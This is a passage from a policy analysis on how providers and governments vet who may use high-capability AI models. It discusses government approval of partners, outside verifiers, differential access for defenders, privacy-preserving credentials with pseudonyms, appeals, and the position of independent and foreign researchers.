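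Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Four days later it lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

In July, CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in Glasswing and Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026), summarizing the same CNBC report, described a central body within a new program, Gold Eagle, that would decide which partners could use new models.

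The official account of Gold Eagle is much narrower. *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) describes a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs, with no named agency in charge of daily operations. CNBC's report could still be true, because the executive order covers the clearinghouse and the selection of partners in separate sections. In August the White House completed its framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but the tests were still voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

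The strongest evidence of shared control is that Anthropic now reviews every application for its Specialized tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government". It is unclear whose decision would stand if the two disagreed.

The government also hasn't published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether an organization qualifies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The paper also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for designating models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that NIST publish criteria for partners based on what an organization does. Federally funded research centers, which can't take money from AI developers and so have no financial stake in the result, would assess the models, and government agencies would make the final decision. After the June standoff,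 Anthropic called for a "durable, transparent process" and for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

Agencies within a government may also disagree. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic when the Commerce Department imposed the export controls. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at other agencies, meanwhile, wanted to use Mythos but had no clear direction on how to get it.

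Security clearances are the obvious precedent. A clearance establishes that the government trusts someone, but the holder still needs a work-related reason to see a particular file. The AI programs mostly lack this second requirement, which a provider could add by requiring an approved project as well as a credential. But in 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and a register of everyone with access to restricted biology would be a valuable target too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, raises a similar concern about keeping sensitive details of AI models in federal systems.

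Foreign users have little influence over these decisions. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that leaders at the June G7 summit discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, but knew they could not ignore the best models. A hospital in France may therefore depend on US officials who owe it no explanation. The European Union has so far left such choices mostly to developers. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists access for vetted users as one possible safety measure, and developers do the vetting.

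### Professional bodies, universities and employers

A professional body can judge technical competence better than a government clerk or a software company can, and it can still discipline someone who changes employers, as medical boards do. But cybersecurity and virology have no equivalent of a medical license. A virologist's qualifications are a degree, a publication record and permission to work in a particular laboratory. Creating a license would take years, and established members might set requirements that keep out newcomers.

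Universities and employers already know their people. A biosafety committee can read a project plan, a supervisor can notice when someone's questions are unrelated to the project, and an administrator can end access the day a person leaves. Universities also vouch for their members online through eduGAIN, a system that lets researchers log in through their own university to use a journal or computing service elsewhere, without the outside service seeing their password.

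However, an institution that wants access has a reason to approve its own staff leniently, and some institutions supervise far better than others. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked at an institution that had more experience with dangerous pathogens than almost any other.

Anthropic already leaves part of the vetting to employers. For the two higher tiers, an administrator can add only members of the team named in the application, and each member must meet the tier's security requirements. This is reasonable because Anthropic can assess the organization without investigating every employee. But much of the risk then depends on the customer's administrator instead of Anthropic's reviewers, and Anthropic may never examine the administrator's decisions.

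### Independent verifiers

An independent verifier could check an applicant once and issue a credential that several AI companies accept. Applicants would not have to repeat the process, no company would have to judge a competitor, and a revoked credential could stop working at all of the companies at once. But the verifier would need income. If applicants pay, it may attract business by being lenient, and if AI companies pay, it may adopt their preferences.

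Websites already depend on outside verifiers called certificate authorities, which confirm who controls a web address and sign certificates that browsers trust. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. One failed verifier had endangered users everywhere, but browser makers could respond because they had kept the power to reject it. AI companies should keep the same power over outside credential issuers.

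These precedents support dividing the work among several bodies. An independent verifier can establish identity, while employers and professional bodies confirm an applicant's competence and current projects. Governments can publish the criteria for the highest-risk categories and contribute background checks. The AI company has to check credentials at the moment of use and should be able to suspend access in an emergency, but someone else should review disputed suspensions. The drawback is that each additional body can delay an urgent application.

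### Which defenders should come first

Eligibility can depend on more than trustworthiness. Under differential access, developers give defenders more capability than attackers can get, and they favor defenders whose work protects many other people. Policy researchers set out four such schemes for cybersecurity in June 2025. The last column lists the closest 2026 program to each.

| Scheme | Who gets access | Nearest match |
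|---|---|---|
| Support for infrastructure security | Many vendors and startups that protect power companies and similar operators get early access, with light identity checks | Glasswing, in part |
| Authorization for researchers | Many vetted researchers can request exploits that a filter blocks for everyone else, with extra logging | Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program |
| A rapid-response group | A small group of companies whose software millions of people use, such as Apple, tests and repairs it early | Glasswing |
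| Attack testing as a service | Almost nobody can use the model directly, but its owner runs simulated attacks for others and reports the weaknesses | Managed services that approved security firms run for their clients using Claude, in part |

The first scheme suits models with modest abilities and the last suits the most dangerous ones. For models in between, a developer would rank defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much the rest of society depends on them. Apple scores highly on both. A rural hospital may be critical to its patients but have nobody who can run an advanced model safely, so it might benefit more if its security supplier had access.

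Each scheme has drawbacks. Researchers may object to detailed logging of confidential work, and a closed group of large companies could gain an advantage over smaller rivals. Attack testing would require hospitals or power companies to open sensitive systems to the model's owner. If the owner were an intelligence agency, these organizations might also worry that the agency would keep the flaws it found for its own use.

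Deciding whose security matters most is a political judgment that can't be made by checking identities. Executive Order 14409 reflects one such judgment by naming rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that federal agencies should help. This is a reason to have public criteria, even if companies still decide individual cases. A penetration-testing firm that Anthropic rejected could then see whether the company considered it untrustworthy or gave others priority.

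### Proving one fact without giving a name

After the June export controls, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A provider could do this without collecting passports by accepting privacy-preserving credentials, which let someone prove a single fact and keep the rest private. A university, for example, could issue one to a virologist.

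1. **Issue.** The university records the virologist's name, nationality, biosafety training and other facts. It combines each fact with a different random number and computes a hash, a short code that anyone can recompute from the same inputs but can't feasibly reverse. It signs the list of hashes together with a public key from the virologist's phone.
2. **Selective disclosure.** The AI provider asks for proof of biosafety training. The phone sends the signed list, that one fact and its random number.
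3. **Verification.** The provider recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the university's signature. The phone also signs a random message with its private key, as a passkey does, so a copied credential is useless without the phone.
4. **Revocation.** The university assigns the credential a position in a long public list of zeros and ones. If the virologist leaves, the university changes the 0 at that position to 1. The provider downloads the whole list, so the university doesn't learn whose credential the provider is checking.

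In symbols, the hash for fact *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *fact*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the random number. Without *r*ᵢ, the provider could compute the hash of each of about 200 nationalities and see which one appears in the list. Mobile driver's licenses already work in much this way, and an EU regulation from 2024 requires member states to offer digital identity wallets with selective disclosure.

The phone shows the same signed list every time, so two services that compare records can tell that they have the same visitor. To prevent this, the university could issue many single-use copies, each with new random numbers. Alternatively, the phone could use a zero-knowledge proof to show the provider that it holds a valid signature over the required fact, without revealing the signature or the list.

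The provider still has to decide which issuers' signatures to accept. If it accepts 10,000 universities, an attacker only needs to get a credential from the most careless one. And if a university certifies training that never took place, every later step will still succeed, because cryptography can't correct a false claim.

### Anonymity and audit

If a provider could not link a user's requests at all, it could not detect decomposition or stop one person from opening many accounts. A pseudonym solves part of this problem. The phone can compute

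pseudonym = *H*(secret in the credential, name of the provider)

and prove that it did so correctly. The virologist then has the same pseudonym on every visit to Anthropic and a different one at OpenAI. Anthropic can review the requests together and block the pseudonym after misuse without knowing the person's name. But the two companies can't tell when someone has divided a dangerous question between them, and after an attack the police would have only a pseudonym.

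Investigators could recover a user's name if the phone also had to supply it in encrypted form, with the decryption key held outside the AI company. To guard against abuse, the system could divide the key among several bodies, such as a court, a privacy regulator and a professional body, and require any two to cooperate. Users would then stay anonymous only as long as those bodies refused to act, and a researcher in a country with weak courts has good reason to doubt that they would refuse. But if no one can recover the name, the credential loses much of its value as a deterrent, and deterrence is the main benefit Wybitul expects from a basic identity check.

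No technical method can fully satisfy both demands. Requests can also identify the people who make them, since a virologist's questions may describe unpublished work that only one laboratory is doing. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which summarizes how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. Summaries can reveal a new kind of misuse, but a reviewer who wants to end someone's access still needs to trace the misuse to an account.

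Providers could ask for more identification as the risk of a request rises. A pseudonym might be enough for a student with a question about viral surface proteins, while providers could reasonably require a real name from someone who wants help engineering a virus. Current programs are much closer to requiring real names. Anthropic requires individuals to verify their identity with a government document even for its lowest cybersecurity tier.

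### Appeals

Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies. Its rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. Older systems give people more ways to contest a decision. People who lose a US security clearance normally get written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel, although the government can withhold these steps for national security reasons. Scientists whom the government refuses access to select agents can also appeal in writing.

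Providers have reasons to resist explaining denials in detail and hearing appeals. An attacker would learn from a detailed explanation which evidence to forge next time, and the explanation may depend on classified information. Appeals also take experienced reviewers away from new applications.

Appeals would also let in some attackers. In the earlier hypothetical of 100,000 applicants, of whom 1% were malicious, reviewers rejected 900 malicious applicants and 4,950 legitimate ones. Suppose all of them appeal, and the panel approves 80% of the legitimate applicants and 5% of the malicious ones. It would give access to 3,960 more legitimate applicants and 45 more malicious ones, raising the number of attackers with access from 100 to 145.

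That tradeoff looks worthwhile for malware analysis, where one more attacker adds little to what criminals can already do, but it might not be for the most dangerous biology. A provider could therefore offer full appeals at the lower tiers and, at the top, a narrower review of whether the reviewers followed their own criteria, which would still have to be published.

### Independent researchers

Anthropic's rules treat the same evidence differently depending on who presents it. A recent public credit for discovering a flaw can help a testing firm qualify for the Red Team tier, but an independent researcher with the same credit can apply only for the Defense tier. The researcher might be able to get around this by forming a company, which suggests that eligibility depends partly on legal formalities.

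Still, an organization can run background checks, restrict its network, notice odd behavior and compensate victims in ways that an individual can't. A researcher working alone has no colleague who might report misuse. But tens of thousands of skilled people work outside large firms, and many of them look for flaws in widely used open-source software that few companies pay to secure.

A sponsor could close some of this gap. Individuals can't apply for a US security clearance on their own, because a government agency or contractor has to sponsor them. A university, an open-source foundation or a company that runs bug bounties could similarly vouch for a researcher, provide a monitored workspace and accept some responsibility for misuse. But sponsors might favor people they already know, so a provider would also need to let strong applicants without connections apply directly.

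### Applicants from countries without recognized certificates

A rule can exclude people from certain countries without naming those countries. Anthropic asks organizations for a business registration number and says that links to public registries speed up its review. A legitimate firm starts at a disadvantage if its national registry keeps only paper records. So does a laboratory in a country that has no certificate for work with dangerous pathogens, even if its scientists are the first to encounter a new outbreak.

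Providers can't easily tell a small foreign laboratory from a front for a hostile government. If they accept weaker evidence from some countries, attackers will claim to be from those countries. Export controls may also require a provider to refuse an applicant, however good the applicant's evidence is.

The US Educational Commission for Foreign Medical Graduates offers a model for assessing individuals without relying on a foreign license. It confirms each doctor's qualifications directly with the medical school that issued them and requires the doctor to pass exams. A verifier for AI access could likewise contact a laboratory's funders and collaborators, and test an applicant's knowledge in a supervised interview. This would cost far more than a $2 identity check. If applicants had to pay, the fee would fall most heavily on the researchers the process was meant to help, so AI companies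 or public health funders would probably have to cover it.
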